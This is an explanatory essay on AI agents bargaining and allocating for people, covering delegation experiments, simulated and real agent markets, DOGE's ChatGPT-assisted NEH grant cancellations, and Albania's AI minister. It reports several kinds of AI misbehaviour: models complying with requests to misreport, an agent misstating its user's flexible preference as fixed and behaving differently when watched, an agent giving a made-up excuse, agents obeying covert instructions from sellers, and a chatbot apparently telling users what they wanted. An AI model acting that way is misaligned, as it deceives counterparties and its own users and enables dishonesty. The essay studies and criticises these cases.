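An employer or lender that uses a model applies it to every applicant, but when people have their own agents, nobody decides the overall allocation. Who gets a second-hand bicycle, and at what price, depends on the deals many agents make with one another, each acting for one user. People may resent a bad offer even when it comes from a machine, and the agent's user may be embarrassed by what it does on their behalf.

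### What people expect when a model splits money

Economists use two simple games to study how people divide money. In the **dictator game**, one player splits a sum with a recipient, who has no say. In the **ultimatum game**, the recipient can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing in the dictator game and accept any offer above zero in the ultimatum game. Real players often share and often reject offers that seem unfair.

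*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examines whether people apply the same standards when a player hands the decision to a language model. The researchers asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Half read that a person had made the split, and half that the person had delegated it to a model. To measure shared norms instead of private opinions, the researchers paid a 50p bonus to anyone who matched their group's most common answer on a randomly chosen split.

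Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But eight of the 11 splits, from giving nothing to giving £7, got lower ratings when they came from a model. Ratings ran from −1 to 1 in steps of two-thirds of a point. The largest difference, for giving £4, was 0.21 points, or less than a third of a step.

Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that people judged a model's selfish splits more harshly than a person's, and the difference was larger on average for splits that favoured the dictator. But people also rated the equal split 0.20 points lower when it came from a model, even though it was fair. They may therefore disapprove partly of delegating the decision at all.

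In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer in the ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ significantly when a model rejected the offer for its user. People seem to object more to a model that makes offers than to one that rejects unfair ones. When a model made the offer, people thought rejecting a low offer was no more appropriate than usual, but rejecting one above half was more appropriate. An offer of £8 out of £10 leaves the model's user with £2, and people apparently thought a model should not give away so much of its user's money.

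These ratings are evidence about norms, and people may behave differently when money is at stake. In earlier experiments that Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, people were more likely to reject a low offer from an AI system than one from a person. A 2003 study with simpler computers found the reverse.

### Cheating through a machine

Users may also ask a machine to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

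| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example reports from which the program would learn | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues ran the experiment with 597 people and got very similar results from another 801, who could choose whether to delegate. They argue that vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to put the lie into words, as they would by writing "if the die shows 2, report 6".

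The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People picking at random would have chosen that setting 14 per cent of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories.

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. The human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded. When instructions asked for the highest possible reports, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Many human agents reported honestly even though it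 cost them money.

The researchers repeated the study with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating.

Warnings made the models more honest, but the most reliable one was an explicit ban on misreporting in that particular task, added to the end of the user's message. A company would find it hard to add such a ban for every task its customers might delegate. Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may refuse more often, but GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the warnings in the die task.

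### From false reports to unequal shares

In both tasks, participants reported a fact, so cheating meant lying. A player who keeps all the money in a dictator game lies to nobody, so the honesty rates can't predict how much people would give through an agent. The tax task is closer to dividing money, because every dollar a participant hid reduced the charity's share.

The effect of vague instructions is more likely to carry over. A user who says "Get me the best deal you can" names the goal and leaves the methods to the machine, much as with the dial. Psychologists call the resulting detachment from harm done on one's behalf "moral distance". It can also arise with human agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier dictator-game experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people tended to choose the agents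 who would give least.

A formula that Niszczota and Antoniou use shows how moral distance could change a split. If the norm is to give *n* and a player gives a smaller amount *c*, the player's utility is

*x* − *γ*(*n* − *c*)²,

where *x* is the money the player keeps and *γ* is how much breaking the norm bothers them. Suppose someone has £10, the norm is to give £5 and *γ* is 0.25. Their best choice is to give £3. If handing the decision to an agent halved *γ*, their best choice would be to give £1. These values are invented, and nobody has shown that delegation to a language model has an effect of this size.

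*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation can also make people more cooperative. In this dilemma, members of a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid the risk of a shared loss. Users may feel less responsible for a stingy offer when a model makes it, but the ratings from the UK suggest that other people won't excuse the offer for that reason.

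Agents can also mislead the other side without being asked. In a negotiation reported in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a user told the agent to aim for a preference but give it up if necessary, and warned it not to make up a firmer limit. The agent then told the other side that the preference was "non-negotiable". When the experiment included a user, agents were substantially more likely to do this, and they made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. Presenting flexible preferences as fixed had almost no relation to how well the agents did, so they put their users' reputations at risk for little benefit.

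### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Most everyday bargaining starts with a search for someone to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also simulated this search. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, created up to 100 fictitious customers and 300 fictitious businesses and gave each a language model as its agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one.

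A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included everything requested. The researchers set the value of a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items, and measured the customer's gain as

gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase met the whole request and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the dish costs $11 on average, so that the request is worth $22. An agent that pays $9 at a suitable restaurant gains $13 for its user. One that pays $8 at a restaurant without live music loses $8.

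Bansal and colleagues compared the sum of these gains with the largest possible total, which is reached when every customer buys from the cheapest suitable business. When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that maximum. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading companies' models still did better than a rule that bought the cheapest matching meal without checking for seating or music.

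The agents had an advantage over that rule because only they could ask about amenities. The study also had no human shoppers, so it doesn't show that people would gain by delegating. Its total includes only the customers' gains, so a lower price raises it even though the business loses what the customer saves.

When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its customers' results.

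All the models also favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. If agents rarely wait for a second offer, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices or improving its food. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, and a busy person might do the same.

Some businesses in the simulation made false claims about themselves or tried to covertly instruct the customers' agents. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent them money, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt. In the Tencent simulation, by contrast, the workers could not plead with the allocator.

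These models are now a generation or more old, but newer studies still find a preference for whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, draws conclusions about a model's preferences among hotels or brands only after the model has shown that it doesn't simply take the first option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), which measures a marketing cue's influence by how much more a seller can charge without losing the sale, found a strong bias towards early options among AI shoppers. The order of products in a list can matter as well as the order of offers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which shopping agents picked from the top half of the page 77 per cent of the time.

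Exact totals from simulated markets are somewhat suspect. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined a simulation in which safeguards appeared to make buyers and sellers much better off, but most of that benefit depended on how the researchers had set up the agents. In simpler tests with scripted sellers, safeguards increased total welfare only when the sellers' behaviour destroyed value. Otherwise, they could just move money between buyers and sellers, or reduce total welfare.

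### A real market among Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had $100 to spend, and their agents bargained with one another in a Slack channel, where nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

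Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market but did not carry out their deals. In two of the four versions, each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. In the other two, including the real one, everyone had Opus. This let Anthropic compare how the same person or object did with different agents.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
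|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average price was about $20, so a user with the weaker model lost roughly 12 or 13 per cent on a typical item. Some differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

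If everyone upgraded from Haiku to Opus, these estimates suggest that the seller's extra $2.68 and the buyer's $2.45 saving would nearly cancel, and the price would rise by only 23 cents. Most of the price advantage therefore came from having a better agent than the other side. The additional deals could be a real gain, because a voluntary trade can benefit both people. But in a market with both models, Opus may have taken some of those deals from Haiku's users.

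The employees did not clearly notice the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic also showed them the results of all four versions without revealing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus.

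An ordinary user would find the difference even harder to notice. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may be pleased with the deal and wouldn't know that a better agent would have sold it for $65.

The trial was small, and the participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made both models. They presumably wanted to stay on good terms with their colleagues. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison. The agents also made odd mistakes. One bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another explained a late reply by claiming to have been busy moving house.

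### Does the stronger model always win?

Other studies also find that agents differ in bargaining skill, but their findings conflict on whether bigger or newer models bargain better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had buyer and seller agents bargain over the prices of real consumer products. Anthropic considers its own results similar to that study's findings on model size. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of the research, concludes that people may need the "best" agent to negotiate for them.

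But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it negotiated. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, earned its buyer an expected profit of $2,782, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2, even though 15 per cent of its negotiations ended without a deal and it agreed to irrational terms in another 12 per cent. GPT-5.2 tended to reach more balanced agreements, which may please both parties, but a buyer uses a delegate to advance its own interests.

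Results may depend on an agent's instructions as well as its model. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a large competition between AI negotiators, associates warmth with more deals and better results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people varied considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue what they want. In an abstract for a talk on this research, Imas reports that outcomes were, if anything, more unequal when agents bargained than when people bargained themselves.

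That result weakens an attractive argument for delegation, that an agent could help people who are bad at haggling or hate doing it. They would gain if a standard agent served everyone equally well. But if results depend on the user's instructions, people who explain themselves badly to a salesman may also give an agent poor instructions.

### Gains and risks as models improve

Users could gain most where searching and asking questions take a lot of time. An agent can ask 50 restaurants about parking in the time it takes a person to ring one. In Project Deal, 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could reduce the power of online platforms over their users. For instance, an agent that compares several shops doesn't have to follow the order in which any of them displays its products.

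The differences between models in the Microsoft simulation suggest that better models should get less confused by long lists of options and resist crude tricks more often. Companies that build shopping agents could deal with the preference for first offers without waiting for better models, by having their software collect offers for a fixed time and shuffle them before the model sees any. Asking the user to confirm large purchases would have prevented the duplicate snowboard. Such checks take up some of the time that agents save, and *Choose Your Agent* points out that studies of autonomous negotiation have mostly left out how much control the user should keep.

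Moral distance won't shrink in the same way, because it comes from the user. A more capable agent might carry out a vague instruction such as "get me the best deal" even more effectively, including at other people's expense. Developers could train it to refuse dishonest methods, but it could still drive a hard bargain with a desperate seller without being dishonest.

Inequality between users could also persist no matter how good the models become, since the price of a bicycle depends on how the buyer's agent compares with the seller's. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines the problem as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. The number of agents could matter even if everyone used the same model. A landlord with hundreds of agents could contact every seller in a city before a family with one agent had arranged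 a viewing.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses two remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It presents neither as easy. A basic service would help people who have no agent, but wealthier users could still pay for a better agent. Matching agents by ability would protect weaker agents from stronger ones, but it could also shut the weaker agents' users out of the markets with the best goods.

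For some goods, an institution can choose rules that leave a cleverer agent little to exploit. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models as delegates in matching systems like those that assign pupils to schools. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first offers places to the pupils who ranked it top. A family that puts a popular school first and misses out may find its second choice already full, so it can do better by falsely ranking a safer school top. The agents thoroughly exploited such opportunities to misreport preferences.

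Other systems are strategy-proof, meaning nobody can do better by misstating their preferences. These worked even more reliably with the models than they do with people, who sometimes try to game the rules when honesty would serve them best. A city that assigns school places this way gives families little reason to pay for a more skilled agent. Private sales have no such system, but a fixed price has a similar effect because it leaves the agents nothing to haggle over. But it also prevents a buyer with little money from negotiating a lower price.

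## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

Most of the experiments described so far involved imaginary goods or small sums. In April 2025, the US government used ChatGPT's answers when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, museums and universities. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects.

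Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and their lawsuits produced an unusually detailed account of how officials used a language model. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who decided the case, pieced the events together from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### From executive order to cancellation letter

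NEH normally takes a long time to award a grant. Outside experts review the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. Before these cancellations, NEH had almost never taken a grant back. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cases, and those he described involved grantees who had broken the terms.

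In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and environmental justice, as far as the law allowed. He separately ordered them to stop funding "gender ideology". In February, he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body in the president's office charged with cutting spending.

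NEH staff rated the connection between these subjects and each grant awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "melting pot" and "gay", and listed some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

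Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the grants' short descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. McMahon doesn't name the model, but ChatGPT's default at the time was GPT-4o.

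These are three of the grants for which ChatGPT answered yes:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War | It "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Restoring a house in Albany, New York, that dates from the Dutch colonial period | It celebrates "the historic architecture and culture of Dutch colonial period in Albany" |
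| A history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes and waste programmes | The industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", followed by the tag "#DEI" |

The reason given for the documentary at least mentions a subject that people associate with DEI. The reason for the house would apply to almost any old building, and the reason for the plastics project includes no connection to DEI.

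Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale", combined them with the NEH staff's ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written any of the reasons. In an email on 1 April, he objected that the government couldn't justify cancelling a project if the stated reason showed that the project had no DEI component, but he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

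Fox sent the cancellation letters himself, from an address outside the agency's usual channels and with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version said NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a grantee could not have known there was a classification to dispute. One recipient, Elizabeth Kadetsky, was about to start a $60,000 book project on the antiquities trade. She alleges that NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job to do it.

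### What ChatGPT classified and what the staff chose

DOGE's lists named about 1,477 grants for cancellation, of which 1,057 carried a DEI label. Not all of these labels came from ChatGPT, because the lists also included grants that NEH staff had rated. McMahon finds that DOGE cancelled the remaining 400 or so because the Biden administration had awarded them.

According to McMahon's figures, ChatGPT's answers were one source of labels for about 70 per cent of the cancellations, and the staff chose the rest without any such label. These figures don't support the claim in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) that ChatGPT's outputs were the basis for terminating more than 1,400 grants.

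The staff also chose which grants to save. Only about 40 from the Biden years survived, and most of those supported archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cancelling every open grant from those years would therefore have produced a list about 97 per cent the same, without a language model or anyone reading the grants. McDonald testified that the aim, as he understood it, was to start again with as clean a slate as possible.

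ChatGPT was formally an adviser, but its advice mattered mainly when it said a grant related to DEI. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. A "no" from ChatGPT gave little protection, since DOGE cancelled hundreds of grants that had no DEI label. ChatGPT may have mainly supplied reasons for decisions that the staff would have made anyway. Fox said something close to this when he testified that he used the tool to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI.

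### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon decided the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. She ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Authority.** Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair and gave DOGE no power over them. The government itself had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was only advisory.
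- **Free speech.** NEH grants pay for scholars to express their own ideas, not the government's. The First Amendment therefore prevented officials from withdrawing the grants because they disliked a viewpoint or associated the work with a political opponent.
- **Equal protection.** The staff had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as grounds for cancelling grants, which violated the Fifth Amendment.

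Two projects for military veterans illustrate the equal protection finding. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the series recognised their contributions and experiences. It answered no for a literature programme involving veterans in West Texas because the programme "focuses on veterans". The two projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is less controlled than a correspondence audit. But ChatGPT stated what had made the difference, which employers seldom do when they discard a CV.

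The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced wasteful spending, that it didn't have to fund every kind of speech, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. It didn't deny cancelling grants because of their perceived connection with DEI. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own priorities for future grants, within the limits set by Congress and the Constitution. But DOGE had cancelled grants already awarded, and had treated subjects that Congress told NEH to support, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities, as reasons to cancel them.

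McMahon did not decide whether the government had also broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids federal agencies to act arbitrarily. That claim is the most relevant to careless use of a model, so her ruling doesn't establish that an agency breaks the law merely by relying on one-line answers from a chatbot. She called many of the classifications incoherent but held that their accuracy didn't matter to the free speech claim, because officials had acted on what they believed the projects expressed.

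Judge McMahon declared the mass termination "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires [beyond an official's legal powers], and without legal effect", as quoted in ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). She also permanently barred the government from enforcing it, according to Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a summary by the law firm Feldesman, adds that NEH must reinstate the grants and that the government may not spend the money on something else. However, McMahon noted that a grantee seeking to enforce payment might need to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government.

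The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, which here meant until early July. Ascher's analysis, published on 2 July, mentions no appeal. The ruling may be most vulnerable on jurisdiction. The government argued that the dispute was really about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, citing two emergency Supreme Court orders in other grant cases. McMahon found that those orders did not apply because the grantees in her case based their claims on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's powers. A higher court could disagree with her on this without considering any question about ChatGPT.

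### Who is answerable when a model supplies the reason

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. It pointed to Fox's testimony that he had used the tool only to bring out context and inform the rationale. McMahon rejected this defence and compared it to a lawyer blaming AI for invented case citations in a brief. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for flagging it.

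Under her rule, an AI system's classifications become the government's own, for constitutional purposes, when the government adopts them in official action. Without it, an agency could avoid responsibility for an unlawful choice by asking a chatbot to make it. Ascher also concludes that language models are tools, not independent decision-makers, and recommends that agencies use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the output.

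Fox's testimony made responsibility easy to assign in this case. He agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was related to DEI, because it focused on Jewish culture and on women's voices within it. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a software company had written a hidden prompt, or if an official had checked the answers conscientiously and missed a subtle bias. The official would still have adopted the classification, but without choosing the criterion.

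The worst gap in accountability was between the official whose name was on the letters and the people who could have reversed the decisions. The opening section's test for a system is who has to explain a wrong decision and who can reverse it. McDonald's name was on the letters, but he didn't know how DOGE had produced the reasons and couldn't explain why it had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. Fox and Cavanaugh could have reversed a decision, but the letters didn't name them. Grantees had to go to court, where they won a temporary order in 2025 and the final ruling 13 months after the cancellations. They would have faced the same problem if Fox had written every reason himself.

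### Which failures a better model would have fixed

A better model would probably have given fewer absurd answers. It might have classified a museum of fine metalwork or a set of old Boston Pops recordings as having no particular connection with DEI. McMahon suspects that the repeated requests led ChatGPT to produce reasons to call grants DEI because its users seemed to want them. This is plausible, since chatbots often give users the answers they seem to be looking for. Someone could test it by also asking ChatGPT whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI and counting how often the two answers contradicted each other.

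A cleverer model would still have had no definition of the criterion. It might even have found more connections, because "relate at all" is a low threshold and most work in the humanities relates in some way to culture or identity. The prompt also did not let the model ask what the staff meant or answer "it depends". A definition would have helped even with the 2025 model. For instance, the staff could have asked whether a grant's main purpose was to treat people differently by race or sex. Neither a film about a massacre nor repairs to a Dutch house would have met that description.

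A stronger model couldn't have judged applications it never received. Fox and Cavanaugh relied on the short descriptions in the spreadsheet, and Cavanaugh said they didn't consult the applications or the projects' websites. He considered the descriptions thorough. A current AI agent could read a long application and search for the project's website, which could remove much of this problem if officials gave it access and wanted it to check these sources.

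NEH staff had already found that these grants had no connection with the subjects in the executive orders. Every "yes" from ChatGPT therefore contradicted people who knew the programme, and could have prompted a second look. Instead, DOGE overruled the staff each time on the basis of a single answer from a tool with less information.

Nobody measured the error rate either. The staff could have picked 100 "yes" answers at random and asked NEH's reviewers to read the full applications. If the reviewers had disagreed with 40 of them, roughly 40 per cent of the other "yes" answers would probably have been wrong too. Asking ChatGPT every question twice would also have exposed answers that changed from run to run. Both checks would have been worthwhile with any model, and they would have taken little time compared with the years of work the grants supported.

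The aim would have been unlawful however accurate the classifier was. A perfect classifier would have spared the Dutch house but found every project that expressed the disfavoured view, and cancelling those grants most clearly violated the First Amendment. Developers could train a model to refuse such work, but refusals would be unreliable because the question is harmless in itself, and a librarian cataloguing the same projects might ask it. Nothing in the recorded prompt indicated that a "yes" would lead to a grant being cancelled.

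### A similar tool for veterans' contracts

DOGE also used a language model to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and described it in June 2025 in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could supposedly do without them.

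Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the program, was an experienced software engineer with no background in health care or government. Unlike Fox, he gave the model a long prompt with criteria, such as how far a service was from direct patient care. But the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model had little information about what the department needed or could do for itself. It also got basic facts wrong, valuing roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars.

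Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended DOGE's vetting of contracts as common sense. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That is a small fraction of the contracts flagged, so staff may have rejected many of the tool's suggestions, but ProPublica's count was incomplete.

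Saving money on contracts is an ordinary and lawful aim, and Lavingia tried to define his criterion, but the tool still made serious errors because it worked from incomplete documents. A better model would have been more useful here than at NEH, because it could have read whole contracts and extracted their values more accurately. Someone who knew the hospitals would still have had to judge which services they could do without.

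### Prompts as evidence

Courts usually have to infer a discriminatory motive from patterns and circumstances, because people who discriminate rarely write it down. At NEH, a spreadsheet recorded the question and hundreds of the answers. The only reason given for flagging one project was that the book "explores a Black-led project". Ascher calls this a "smoking gun" of a kind extremely rare in constitutional cases. Fox had to put into words what he was looking for, unlike the people in the die-roll experiments who turned a dial towards profit.

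Besides the prompts, McMahon relied on Fox's keyword list, the column headings in the spreadsheets, the two men's testimony and the government's admissions. DOGE had also announced on social media that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". She could probably have found the same motive without the ChatGPT log, but the log tied that motive to individual grants and recorded a reason for each.

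The evidence was also hard to obtain. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. The prompts emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller disclosure, which added about 3,700 documents. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the grantees asked for sanctions over the lost messages. McMahon refused, partly because the grantees had won without the messages and partly because they hadn't proved that anyone meant to destroy evidence.

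Officials who want to avoid a similar defeat could stop saving their prompts or write vaguer ones. "Which of these grants fit our priorities?" might produce much the same list and leave far less for a court to examine. Requiring officials to keep every prompt and answer would address deleted logs but not evasive wording. To detect discrimination behind a vague prompt, a court or auditor would need to rerun the saved prompt on matched descriptions, such as two veterans' projects that differ only in the veterans' ethnicity.

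## How governments split decisions between AI systems and officials

At NEH, DOGE staff adopted a chatbot's answers as reasons to cancel grants, and the court held the government responsible for those answers. Other governments promise a more orderly split, in which a system does part of the work and officials keep the final say. How much this leaves to officials depends on the system's part, which might be to pick the winner of a contract, choose whose file an official opens, or flag a possible mistake in a file the official would have read anyway.

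| | Kind of system | Task | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, public tenders | Chatbot built with Microsoft and OpenAI technology | Originally, awarding contracts | Officials decide, and work on the new procurement system is about to start |
| Britain, Universal Credit | Conventional machine learning | Choosing which claims staff review | On trial |
| US states, food stamps | Described only as "AI" | Flagging likely errors before payment | States are buying it |

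### An AI minister for Albania's tenders

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama announced that responsibility for awarding public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, would pass from the ministries to Diella. Firstpost quotes him as promising a "step-by-step" transition.

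Rama argued that software would leave no room for subjective decisions, favouritism or political interference. El País (Uruguay) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the government played parliament a recorded speech in which the avatar said it had no personal interests and promised decisions free of nepotism and corruption.

If software scores the bids, companies can still bribe the people who write its instructions, maintain it or draft the specifications, because those people now have power over the result. A specification that only one company can meet decides the winner before any bid arrives. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* noted that the government had not published details of how the software would work. Without those details, a losing company can't challenge how the bids were scored.

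Events have since made this objection harder to dismiss. Anti-corruption prosecutors allege that officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group in return for bribes. They have charged the agency's director, who was placed under house arrest. El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anybody used Diella itself for wrongdoing. Separately, the actor Anila Bisha has gone to court over the use of her face and voice. According to DW, she says she licensed them to the e-Albania chatbot for a year and never heard that they would be used for a minister.

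Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders yet. Nearly a year after the announcement, Reida Kashta, the head of the public procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. In November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

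Rama also gave a much more modest description of Diella in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said it would draw on more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer had to collect paperwork for a bid, and would oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of offers. The government's summary of the event adds that people would keep making the decisions. In 14 months, Diella's planned role had changed from making allocation decisions to advising on them. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella, and promised that losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand.

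In the same speech, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. These are the government's own figures, and officials can also rig tenders that have several bidders. But if the figures are right, ordinary reforms achieved most of that fall before Diella existed. The government could find out what Diella adds by running it on old tenders, including some that courts have found to be rigged, and comparing its choices with the officials'.

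On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to the decrees behind Diella's appointment. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the majority found that it couldn't review decrees of this kind in this way, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

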